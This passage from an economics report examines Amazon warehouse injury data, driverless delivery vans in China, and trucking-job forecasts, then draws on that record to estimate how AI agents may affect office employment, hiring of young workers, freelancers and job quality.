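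*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's Democratic majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes an internal Amazon project on injuries called Soteria. The team found that pausing discipline over speed and giving people more time off both lowered the risk of injury, and it asked to make the policies permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. A second team later attributed injuries to workers' "frailty". Another project, Elderwand, estimated how many repetitions a picker could do in a shift before the risk of back injury rose, but Amazon did not adopt the limit.

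In its response, Amazon called Soteria unsound, citing a review by its own economists, and said it never used the paper. It also pointed to a Washington State judge who, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling counts seriously in Amazon's favor, but it doesn't show that the pace is harmless. On Elderwand, Amazon said it had tested whether forced breaks slowed the work and reduced strains, and found them ineffective. But tests of breaks that don't reduce the number of repetitions are weak evidence about a limit that would.

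Amazon's broadest argument was that its deliveries had become faster while its injury rate fell. But it attributed the speed to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, the faster deliveries are not evidence about whether faster picking causes injuries.

The committee also found that Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 across the industry. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4, but it employs nearly 80% of the workers in that group, so it is largely being compared with itself. Neither comparison isolates the effect of robots, because Amazon's productivity targets also differ from its rivals'.

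All of these rates depend on employers recording injuries properly. The committee alleged that Amazon's on-site first-aid staff delayed referrals to outside doctors, which would keep some injuries off the forms. Amazon denied this and said an OSHA investigation had found only small clerical errors. Under-recording would distort the comparison between buildings with and without robots only if it were more common in one kind than the other. That is possible, since the robotic fulfillment center that committee staff visited had a first-aid clinic and the delivery station without robots did not.

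On December 19, 2024, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement of ten ergonomics cases against Amazon. The company agreed to pay $145,000, assess the risk of strains at each covered site every year and fix what it feasibly could. The measures the department listed as already in place included adjustable workstations and job rotation, but no limit on the pace of work. The agreement lasts two years, so it is due to expire around the end of 2026. It did not end a separate federal investigation into whether Amazon was hiding its true injury rates.

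### The 2025 figures

Amazon reported that its recordable injury rate in American warehousing in 2025 was 16% lower than in 2024 and 39% lower than in 2019, and that its lost-time injury rate was the same as in 2024 and 79% lower than in 2019. Applied to the coalition's 2019 figures, these percentages imply about 5.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2025, including 1.1 lost-time injuries. The rate for all other recordable injuries would then be 4.4, up from 3.9 in 2019. The estimate is rough, partly because Amazon moved 393 buildings to a different industry category in its 2021 filings, but it suggests that the whole improvement since 2019 was in lost-time injuries, the category that light-duty posts reduce.

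The last year looks better. With lost-time injuries flat, the 16% fall must have come from less severe injuries, which Burtch and colleagues found to be more common with robots. Better workstations may have helped, but so may whatever is reducing injuries elsewhere, since employers across the United States reported the fewest injuries and illnesses in more than 20 years, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) reports that in 2024 Amazon's injury rate was still 80% above its own goal, and that four in ten of its American workers worked at sites where the rate had risen.

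These company-wide figures don't separate robotic sites from others, so they can't show whether robots made the work safer. From 2017 to 2021, the years with a like-for-like comparison, Amazon's robotic centers recorded more injuries per hour worked than its traditional centers for similar goods. Robots may well have prevented some of the worst injuries, but they probably didn't make the work safer overall in those years, and it is unproven that they have since.

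## Driverless delivery: trials, deployments and drivers' jobs

Driving is most of a long-haul trucker's day but only part of a courier's. A courier also loads the vehicle, finds a place to stop, works out which door belongs to the address, hands over the parcel and deals with problems such as a locked gate or a closed road. Each kind of driverless vehicle now in commercial use leaves some of this work to people, who aren't always the ones who used to drive.

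| Task | Sidewalk robot | Delivery drone | Driverless van | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Shop or restaurant staff | Staff at the launch site | Couriers or sorters | Warehouse staff |
| Driving or flying | Robot | Drone | Van, on routes mapped in advance | Truck, mostly on highways |
| Parking | Robot waits outside | Drone hovers or lands | Van stops at a fixed point | Truck stops at a terminal |
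| Finding the door | Customer comes out | Drone flies to a chosen spot outside | Courier or customer covers the last stretch | Not needed |
| Handing over | Customer opens the lid | Customer picks up the package | Station staff or customer unloads | Warehouse staff |
| Exceptions | Remote operators, field staff | Remote pilots | Remote operators, the maker's technicians | Remote staff, mechanics |

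Customers do much of the delivery work that driverless vans can't. In China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026), Zhou Li, a customer in Qingdao, China, scans a code on the side of a van and takes out her order. The delivery costs 9.9 yuan ($1.44) for distances up to 30 kilometers. The saving comes partly from the machine and partly from Zhou's unpaid work, as at a supermarket self-checkout. Loading is harder to pass on to customers, which is one reason companies such as Amazon want to automate their delivery stations.

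### Sidewalk robots and drones

Sidewalk robots and drones have made millions of deliveries, but that is very few compared with the parcel trade. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators of sidewalk robots, reported in October 2025 that it had about 2,700 robots and had made more than 9 million deliveries. Zipline, a drone company, passed 2 million deliveries in January 2026. China's express network handles 9 million parcels in less than half an hour. Robots and drones may have affected couriers on particular campuses or in particular suburbs, but they can't yet have had a visible effect on national employment.

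Wallstreetcn's *Can't Beat AI?* (2026) summarizes a forecast by the bank Barclays that autonomous delivery would cut the cost of a food order from $9 to $1. If hours of work fell in the same proportion, orders would have to grow to nine times today's number to keep total hours constant. Barclays also expects delivery platforms to make up to $16 billion in extra profit by 2035, so customers would not get the whole saving. These are projections for investors and are not evidence of what automated delivery costs today.

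*A welfare based evaluation framework for UAVs in last mile delivery* (2026) projects that 24 of China's 31 provinces will be ready for large-scale drone delivery by 2035. Its test of readiness is whether replacing ground vehicles with drones brings a net gain in welfare. Drivers could still lose heavily under that test, as long as others gain more.

### China's driverless vans

China has by far the largest deployment of driverless delivery vehicles, and it is very recent. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) cites State Post Bureau figures showing more than 6,000 in large-scale use at the end of 2024. Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China's Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers* (2026) reports an industry association's count of 35,000 a year later and 47,000 at the end of March 2026. A survey cited in Economic Daily's *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026)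 found that the fleet had passed 55,000 by the middle of 2026. The counts come from different bodies and may not cover the same vehicles, but together they indicate that the fleet was very small two years earlier.

The vans are boxy electric vehicles without a cab. Two companies, Zelos and Neolix, supply nearly nine in ten of them. The vans mostly run short, fixed routes, and their operators need each city's permission to use its roads. Shenzhen, one of the busiest cities for the vans, had 837 of them working in logistics on 2,890 routes in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026).

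It is unclear how many parcels driverless vans carry. Yicai Global puts their share of express parcel deliveries at 0.7%, which would be about 1.4 billion of the 199 billion parcels that China handled in 2025. An industry source says in Cailian Press's *无人物流车加速转向城配场景* (2026) that express companies make up 40% or less of the vans' customers. If express companies had 40% of the 47,000 vans, each of those vans would carry only about 200 parcels a day. But China Daily describes a Hangzhou parcel station where each van carries at least 1,500.

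Some of the gap may exist because the 0.7% could be a share of vehicles, not parcels. But many vans do seem to stand idle for much of the day. *无人配送车加速走向规模化* (2026), a promotional article by the large on-demand delivery company SF Intra-city, reports that the company has more than 1,000 vans making just over 50,000 trips a month. That is fewer than two trips a day for each van. The busy stations that journalists visit are probably not typical.

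### What a van costs and how much labor it saves

Driverless vans appeal to businesses because they can cost less than a driver. In Yicai's *比司机便宜一半，无人物流车还是不赚钱* (2026), Lian Chaochun, a vice general manager at the vehicle maker SAIC Maxus, gives the example of Nantong, a city where small workshops make bedding and other household textiles. A sales platform needed someone to collect the goods from the workshops by three-wheeler. A driver would cost at least 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, while a driverless van rents for 2,500 (about $375), so the vans spread quickly.

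Economic Daily also compares a van at 2,500 yuan a month with a courier in one of China's largest cities at 7,000 to 9,000. This overstates the saving, because a van doesn't do everything a courier does. A better estimate uses the article's figures for total savings. About 60% of the 55,000 vans, or 33,000, replace manual work in the last mile, and they save more than 2 billion yuan a year in labor costs, or about 61,000 yuan per van. A big-city courier costs 84,000 to 108,000 yuan a year, so each van replaces the work of roughly 0.56 to 0.72 of a courier, and all 33,000 would replace the work of 19,000 to 24,000 couriers. The real number could be higher, because couriers cost less in smaller cities and the same saving there represents more people.

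Even on this estimate, a van saves about 5,000 yuan of labor a month and costs half that, so it is not one of the barely cheaper machines that are worst for workers. But current rents may not last. Yicai found several platforms inviting bids below 2,000 yuan a month, which is less than the vans cost to run. The makers' investors are in effect paying for some of the saving. Neolix alone had just raised nearly $400 million, according to TechNode's *Autonomous delivery vehicle maker Neolix raises nearly $400 million in Series E* (2026). If rents returned to 2,500 yuan, many quieter routes might no longer be worth automating, though busy ones still would be.

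Sales forecasts need the same caution. Caitong Securities, a Chinese broker, predicts sales of more than 100,000 vans in 2026. The fleet grew by about 20,000 in the first half of the year, so sales would have to reach about 80,000 in the second half. The research firm iResearch forecasts more than 3.5 million vans on the road in 2030. If 60% of those replaced last-mile work and each saved as much labor as today's vans, they would do the work of 1.2 to 1.5 million couriers. This estimate is a reason to take the threat to couriers' jobs seriously, but it relies on a market forecast and assumes that demand for parcels stays the same.

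### Two outlets, two kinds of job

At an outlet of the courier company YTO in Foshan, in southern China, couriers used to take parcels to a neighborhood parcel station on electric three-wheelers, making at least two trips to move about 1,000 parcels. Now a courier loads a driverless van and taps "depart" on a phone, and the van drives itself the 3 kilometers in about 20 minutes. The outlet estimates that its transfer costs have fallen by about 30% and the time couriers spend shuttling by about 40%. Its manager, Ouyang Chaoyang, told China Daily that couriers can use the time to collect parcels and deliver to the door, where they "can create more value".

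The Foshan case is the best example in driverless delivery of a machine working alongside people. The van took over a dull part of the job and left the couriers with the parts that need a person. But the figures come from the outlet itself, and nobody has published how many pickups the couriers made before and after. The vans were also still being tested. Guangming Daily's *数智时代，快递业质效再跃升* (2026) reports that the city had let Neolix test 168 vans for a year and that commercial operation was the next step.

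The vans had a different effect in Juye, a rural county in the eastern province of Shandong, where an outlet of J&T, another courier company, put five of them on its routes to dozens of village parcel stations. They carry nearly half of the parcels that the county's village stations receive, according to Qilu Evening News's *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* (2026). The outlet used to need full-time drivers working in shifts with box trucks, and now two sorters load the vans. The drivers did little besides drive, so when the vans took over the driving, no other part of the job was left to expand.

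Other Juye businesses have stopped hiring outside drivers. A textile company that used to hire trucks through a freight platform to take yarn to five or six factories now uses its own driverless van. The truck drivers who lost those trips never worked for the company, so its claim to have retained jobs would still be true and its payroll would show no loss. A dry cleaner with several branches used to have an employee carry clothes between them all day, and now someone loads the van each morning.

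The Juye vans still need staff to steer them remotely on narrow or dug-up village roads, and technicians to survey every new route before a van can use it. They also stop for about 30 seconds to assess an illegally parked car or a dead traffic light. A dealer for Neolix says that a full van delivers a parcel for 0.08 yuan, compared with 0.24 yuan by hand. Vehicle payments of 2,600 yuan a month and about 20 yuan a day for electricity come to roughly 107 yuan a day, so the dealer's figure is plausible only if a van carries about 1,300 parcels daily. At 500 parcels, the cost is 0.21 yuan each, barely less than delivery by hand. Vehicle and electricity costs alone account for the full 0.08 yuan, so the dealer can't have included the cost of loading and unloading staff.

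### One van and the break-even formula

We can use the Foshan outlet's figures to estimate how much growth would keep couriers' hours constant. Suppose that moving 1,000 parcels to the station took two hours of courier time, including loading and unloading, and that the couriers' other work on those parcels took six more. The 40% cut reduces the two hours to 72 minutes. But the van adds some work for other people. Suppose that station staff spend 10 extra minutes unloading it, and that one remote operator watches 20 vans at once, or 2 minutes per 40-minute round trip.

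| Work per 1,000 parcels | Before the van | With the van |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers' transfer work | 120 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Extra unloading at the station | – | 10 minutes |
| Remote supervision | – | 2 minutes |
| Couriers' other work | 360 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Total | 480 minutes | 444 minutes |

Labor per parcel falls by 7.5%, so the outlet needs about 8.1% more parcels to keep total hours level. Both figures depend heavily on how many vans one remote operator can watch. If an operator could watch only two, supervision would take 20 minutes, labor per parcel would fall by less than 4%, and the outlet would need 3.9% more parcels to keep hours level. This remote work is easy to overlook because the operator may be in another city and work for the van's maker.

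The same formula gives a much worse result for workers in Juye. If the vans replaced four drivers, and the outlet now needs two loaders, a quarter of a remote operator's time and a quarter of a job's worth of unloading at the village stations, labor falls from 4 jobs to 2.5. Parcels would have to grow by 60% to bring back the lost hours. The vans work the same way in both places, but the results differ because the Foshan couriers spent only a quarter of their time on the task the van took over.

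Couriers could also spend the saved time on better service. In the Foshan example, the van frees 36 minutes per 1,000 parcels. If taking a parcel from the station to someone's door takes 3 minutes, delivering just 12 more parcels per 1,000 to the door would keep couriers as busy as before. This is a stronger argument for the van than any effect on prices, but it works only if customers or the outlet will pay for door delivery. Many Chinese couriers earn a fee per parcel, so their pay would rise only if they had extra parcels to handle and the fee stayed the same.

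### What the national figures can show

Parcel volume used to grow fast enough to hide any labor savings. China's express companies handled 13.7% more parcels in 2025 than in 2024, according to CCPIT's *Nation's annual parcel volume hits nearly 200 billion* (2026), which also reported a forecast of 214 billion parcels for 2026, a rise of about 7.5%. Volume actually rose 3.8% in the first ten months of 2026 and fell 0.5% in October, according to *前10个月邮政行业寄递业务量同比增长3.3%* (国家邮政局 [State Post Bureau], 2026). The Foshan outlet in the example would have regained its hours within a year at the 2025 growth rate, but would need more than two years at 3.8%.

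Even then, the van would have created the jobs only if it had attracted the extra parcels itself, and a van that carries parcels between two buildings gives shoppers little reason to order more. There is also no sign that delivery is getting cheaper for customers. Express revenue rose by 6.6% over the same ten months, so revenue per parcel rose by about 2.7%. The vans handle too few parcels to have caused that increase, but it means falling prices can't be creating demand at the moment.

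Neolix's own explanation is that there aren't enough drivers. "This is a labour story before it's a technology story", its executive president, Will Zhao, says in Browning (2026), *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*. That may be true of some of the countries where Neolix wants to sell, which include Japan and South Korea. But it doesn't fit Nantong well, where Lian compared only the monthly costs of a driver and a van and never said that drivers were hard to find. Replacing a driver who costs 5,000 yuan a month with a van that costs 2,500 saves money whether or not drivers are scarce.

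Liu Qiangdong, founder of the retailer JD, told a business forum in 2026 that robots will make all deliveries in the future and couriers won't be needed, Workers' Daily's *当未来机器人送货时，蓝领工人何去何从？* (2026) reports. Liu also said that JD's 700,000 blue-collar workers should not lose their livelihoods. JD plans to send them in batches to more than 120 vocational colleges to learn to repair robots. Of the five claims, Liu comes close to promising job retention but gives up the headcount claim for couriers.

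JD also plans to hire more than 10,000 robot repair specialists over three years. Even if all of them came from the 700,000, that would be about one post for every 70 workers, a lower ratio than at Amazon's automated fulfillment center, where about one job in 25 involved overseeing robots. JD is training people for other trades too, such as childcare and car repair, and some couriers will leave by choice long before robots can do their work. But Workers' Daily notes that JD has not disclosed how long the courses will last, how it will certify people or what it will pay them while they study, and that nobody knows whether repair work could absorb so many workers.

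Causal evidence on how driverless delivery affects drivers' jobs is scarce, because the vans are so new and researchers have often studied other questions. *Employee willingness to collaborate with autonomous delivery robots* (2026), for example, examines what makes delivery workers willing to work with the machines, which is little help in estimating how many of them will keep their jobs. A good study may soon be possible, because more than 100 Chinese cities have opened their roads to the vans at different times. Researchers could compare couriers' employment and pay in cities that opened early and cities that opened later. They would have to account for the possibility that cities with fast-growing parcel traffic opened first, the same selection problem that affects studies of warehouse robots.

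Until someone does this, the safest inferences come from looking at which tasks the vans take over. They have almost certainly taken work from people who only drove between fixed points, such as the shift drivers in Juye. They have probably changed the working day of couriers like those in Foshan without eliminating many of their jobs so far. A labour saving equivalent to about 20,000 couriers is small compared with growth of several billion parcels a year, so the national number of couriers still depends mostly on how much people order.

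### The truck drivers who were supposed to be gone

In December 2016 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, including at least 80% of heavy truck drivers' jobs. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, published a scenario in which up to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million truck drivers expected in Europe and the United States in 2030 would be redundant.

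The number of heavy truck drivers in the United States has instead risen by roughly a fifth, from about 1.7 million in 2016 to a little over 2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The White House estimate had no date, so the rise doesn't refute it. The Forum's scenario does have a date, four years away, and would require an unprecedented collapse in driver employment to come true.

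Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, explained early on why headline estimates of 2 to 3 million jobs at risk were too high. Those figures often included people who aren't truckers in the usual sense, such as drivers of light vans and workers who sell goods from their vehicles. Truckers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, handle paperwork and sometimes move the freight, and someone would still have to do those things. Long-haul driving is the easiest part to automate, but most truckers work on shorter routes. Gittleman and Monaco put the number of jobs at risk at 300,000 to 400,000.

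Mohan and Vaishnav (2022), in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, used a national survey of freight shipments to estimate how many hours of work, rather than how many jobs, driverless trucks could affect. They assumed that the trucks would cover the highway between transfer hubs while people drove the city stretches at each end. Up to 94% of long-haul hours would be exposed if the trucks could run in all weather, but only 10% if they were limited to the southern states, where most companies were testing. They found it unlikely that new short-haul jobs at the hubs would make up for the lost highway work, contrary to developers' claims.

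Their two figures explain much of the gap between the forecasts and the employment count. The technology worked first in good weather on a few highways, and the number of jobs at risk depends on how far it spreads. Since their study, driverless freight has moved from testing to paid service. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. A person may legally drive a truck for 11 hours a day, while a driverless truck could run for about 20, so each one might do the work of two drivers. At that rate, 1,000 driverless trucks would replace about 2,000 drivers, or 0.1% of the occupation. The current number of truckers therefore can't show whether the old forecasts were wrong or premature.

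Tens of thousands of driverless vans already work in and around Chinese cities, although Gittleman and Monaco expected the last mile to be much harder to automate than the highway. The vans avoid the hardest part, carrying parcels to the door, by stopping at parcel stations, where customers often collect their own orders. Most American carriers deliver to the door, so a driverless UPS van would still need someone to carry the parcel. UPS would also have to bargain with the Teamsters over the van's effects before introducing it. American van drivers' jobs would be at greater risk if shoppers were willing to walk to a locker in return for cheaper delivery.

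## What the logistics record implies for forecasts about AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. They mostly do office work, so they affect different workers from those who pick orders or drive vans, but four lessons from logistics may still apply.

Employers' public statements predict little about jobs. Automation affects hiring first, growing demand can hide the replacement of workers, and jobs can get worse even when headcount holds steady. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can test each of these claims, although most of it covers agents together with simpler chatbots.

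### What employers say about agents

Employers tend to promise that robots won't shrink the workforce, but some say openly that AI will. In the June 2025 memo, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff that the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that it would have fewer office workers overall within a few years. Four months later Brady, the company's robotics chief, described its robots as "an augmentation strategy". The leaked robot plans would have kept the American workforce level while sales doubled, so Jassy's forecast went further than they did.

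The difference may have more to do with audiences than with technology. A company that recruits hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers has reasons to reassure them, while one that sells AI services has reasons to tell investors that AI saves labor. So forecasters can't correct employers' statements by assuming they always understate job losses. The roughly 30,000 corporate jobs that Amazon has cut since late 2025 don't confirm the memo either, because companies also cut office jobs to save money or remove layers of management.

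OpenAI describes its own researchers in terms closer to Brady's. "People still set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue", the company wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. This statement describes the tasks people keep, and it would be just as true if the research team were half the size.

Executives have less reason to think about publicity when they answer surveys. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Half said AI would not replace any roles at their company, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure. Companies with at least 500 workers expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, after almost no effect in 2025, while smaller ones expected a gain of about 0.1%.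 Weighted to match the economy, the answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, or just under 0.4% of all jobs.

The large companies therefore agree with Jassy about the direction, but the change they expected within a year was small. It's hard to say how much to trust the number. An earlier version of the work by Baslandze and colleagues shows that these executives forecast their own sales and wages fairly well, but to estimate AI's effect on employment, they have to guess how many people they would have employed without it. An executive who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of it as a job that AI replaced.

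### Fewer young hires, and fewer freelancers

The strongest parallel with logistics is in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees, and split occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

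Employers created this gap by avoiding hiring rather than dismissing people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere, but a gap opened in hiring. Most of the people affected are looking for a first job, so no employer has to notify them. UPS and Amazon have also reduced their need for workers by avoiding hiring.

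Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic data that classify conversations with its model, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but showed no similar decline where they mostly work with the AI. This difference is hard to explain by a general hiring slump and is the best reason to think AI is involved.

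There are serious doubts about how much of the gap AI caused. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate for the most exposed group, from 18% to 9%. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have since lost only reversed that boom. In a national survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13% in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive signs, not as estimates of what AI caused.

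Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could see which Danish workplaces had adopted chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as software development and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found the same decline in jobs for young workers, but it was no different at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. They calculated that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point fall in the share of young workers, or less than a quarter. They also ruled out effects on total hours of more than 2%.

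Their method is better suited to finding causes, but the records end in December 2024, before agents were common in offices. A comparison between workplaces would also miss a firm that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. The American data run 18 months longer, and the gap grew over those months. Together, the studies suggest that hiring is the right place to look for AI's effects, but they don't show how much of the decline comes from AI.

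Freelancers are another group whose losses don't appear on a payroll. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied the spending of companies that use Ramp, an expense management service. The share of spending that went to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that paid freelancers through these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 no longer did so three years later.

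Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with those that had relied on them less. The companies that had relied on freelancers most spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. In a middle group the figure was 30 cents, and Stevens expects the truth to lie between the two. The estimates leave out the salaries of staff who set up and check the AI. The companies that had relied on freelancers most were also spending unusually much on them in late 2021, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. AI spending grew by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most of it must have had other purposes.

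Still, the companies in this study could truthfully say that no employee lost a job to AI, as could the textile company in Juye that stopped hiring outside truck drivers when it got a driverless van. A forecaster who counts only employees will miss this outside work in both industries.

### Steady totals and changing jobs

Overall employment at the companies in the ADP data rose by 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These totals obscure the losses among young workers in more exposed jobs. Even the total for young workers fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of those losses.

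The rising totals could mean that growing demand is more than offsetting the jobs lost to substitution, as it did in warehouses, or that AI is complementing experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Some of that growth may come from the productivity effect, in which AI makes experienced staff more useful and so raises demand for them, but it may also have happened without AI. Payroll records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

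Baslandze and colleagues found some support for the optimistic explanation. Companies that invested in AI mainly to improve products or reach customers reported larger productivity gains, while those that wanted to cut labor costs did not clearly do better than others. New products can create demand for workers. But a company can also win customers from its rivals, which seems to explain much of the growth at French firms with robots. A survey of separate companies can't show how much of the new revenue came from rivals.

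There is less evidence on job quality, but so far it is more favorable than the evidence from the warehouses. In the Danish survey, workers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported more benefits from them, including job satisfaction. About 17% of users in workplaces with active programs had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing the AI's output or fitting it into their team's work, compared with 8% elsewhere. Pay hardly changed, and 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. But the earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, although they may have been ready to move up anyway.

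These results may not hold for agents. A person who uses a chatbot decides what to ask and when to stop, much like a picker who leads a robot. Checking a queue of agents' finished work is more like working at a goods-to-person station, where the next item arrives whether or not the worker is interested. Nobody has yet surveyed enough people who review agents' work to know whether they dislike their jobs for the same reasons as station workers. The comparison suggests asking them about variety, pace and decision authority as well as time saved.

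Agents could also weaken the pay-and-promotion claim inside logistics by taking over some of the supervisory work that Brady expects displaced workers to move into. Equitable Growth's *Adoption of generative AI will have different effects across jobs* estimates that generative AI could affect more than 90% of the tasks of American logistics managers and all the typical tasks of dispatchers and customer service staff, but none of the typical tasks of bus and truck mechanics. These figures cover tasks the technology could speed up or take over, so they aren't forecasts of job losses. But if employers do use it for these tasks, repair work may be a safer promotion for a picker than dispatch work.

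### Where the comparison fails

Robots need money, floor space and years of planning. Amazon's plan for automated delivery stations would have cost about $85 million for each site after the pilot. The median large company in the executive survey planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, or $258 per employee, and the median small company planned to spend $12,500. Much of this spending goes to subscriptions, which a company can start or cancel within a month, without waiting for a warehouse lease to end.

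Agents can therefore spread through an office quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's engineers had moved most of their AI use to its agent, Codex, by December 2025, and its legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026. The average lawyer or recruiter there now gets more than 85% of their AI-generated text from Codex. That share overstates how much they rely on agents, because agents produce far more text per task than chatbots do. OpenAI is also an unusual employer. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, cite a finding that only 11% of S&P 500 companies have deeply integrated AI. Reorganizing work around a tool takes longer than buying it, as Amazon found when managers ignored its scheduling software.

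Agents' abilities are also growing faster than those of warehouse robots. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents' abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents also failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. A job that includes both kinds of task will still need a person, and that person's time may become more valuable, as the O-ring model predicts. Office jobs often contain more tasks than a picker's job, so a firm must automate more tasks before it can save the whole wage.

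The best evidence against rapid replacement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, even though two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks, so a model can score well and still produce work that an employer would send back.

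This is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon replace whole jobs at Epoch, but a weaker reason to doubt that they reduce hours. A robotic arm can remove most of the work from a stowing station even if managers wouldn't consider it a good stower. Agents may also meet the standard before long. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% in November, 17 points more than the leaders in the October report.

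Robots and agents also affect different people. Sartor and colleagues find that exposure to robots is highest in jobs with lower pay and less education, and in industries such as trucking and warehousing, while exposure to generative AI follows the reverse pattern. Higher pay strengthens the incentive to automate, as it does in logistics. Office staff tend to stay longer than warehouse workers, so a company can rely less on departures to reduce its office workforce without layoffs.

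Demand for some office work may be less elastic than demand for parcels. A company files one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes, and it processes only as many invoices as its sales require. Demand for software and legal advice is more likely to grow as prices fall, because many people and small firms want them but can't afford them today. A single forecast for all office work averages over these cases and will probably be wrong for most of them.

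### A worked forecast

The same break-even formula that applies to conveyors applies to agents, with one more input, the time that people spend checking. If agents take over a share *a* of the hours and checking uses up a share *k* of the time saved, labor per unit falls by

*s* = *a* × (1 − *k*)

Suppose an accounts office needs 100 hours to process 1,000 invoices. Agents take over 40 of those hours, and people spend 10 hours, a quarter of that time, checking and correcting the agents' work. The office now needs 70 hours, so labor per invoice has fallen by 30%. It must process 1,429 invoices, about 43% more, to keep 100 hours of work. If agents take over 60 of the 100 hours and checking still takes a quarter of that time, labor per invoice falls by 45%, and the office needs 82% more invoices.

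The table shows break-even growth for other assumptions.

| Share of hours agents take over | Checking uses 10% of time saved | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| 40% | 56% | 43% | 25% | 11% |
| 60% | 117% | 82% | 43% | 18% |
| 80% | 257% | 150% | 67% | 25% |

In the 40% case, break-even growth depends more on the share of hours agents take over than on the cost of checking. Raising the share by 10 points lifts break-even growth from 43% to 60%, while lowering the checking cost by 10 points lifts it to 52%. Errors in forecasting the share also matter more when the share is larger. A forecaster who expects agents to take over 60% of hours when the actual share is 70% underestimates break-even growth by 29 points.

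Forecasters know less about the time people spend checking agents' work than about any other input. Fortune reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The number of interventions doesn't measure how long they took, which is what matters for a forecast.

OpenAI's success rates illustrate how sensitive the result is. Suppose a team hands all its work to agents, checks every result, and redoes every failure from scratch. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, a 46% success rate saves the team 36% of its hours, and a 23% rate saves 13%. If checking takes a quarter as long, a 46% rate saves 21%, but a 23% rate adds 2% to the team's hours. In work that is slow to check, agents could therefore go from useless to very useful within seven months. Most teams would save more by giving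 agents only the tasks agents are good at. OpenAI's researchers presumably do this already, so the 46% rate probably overstates how often agents would succeed across all of a researcher's work.

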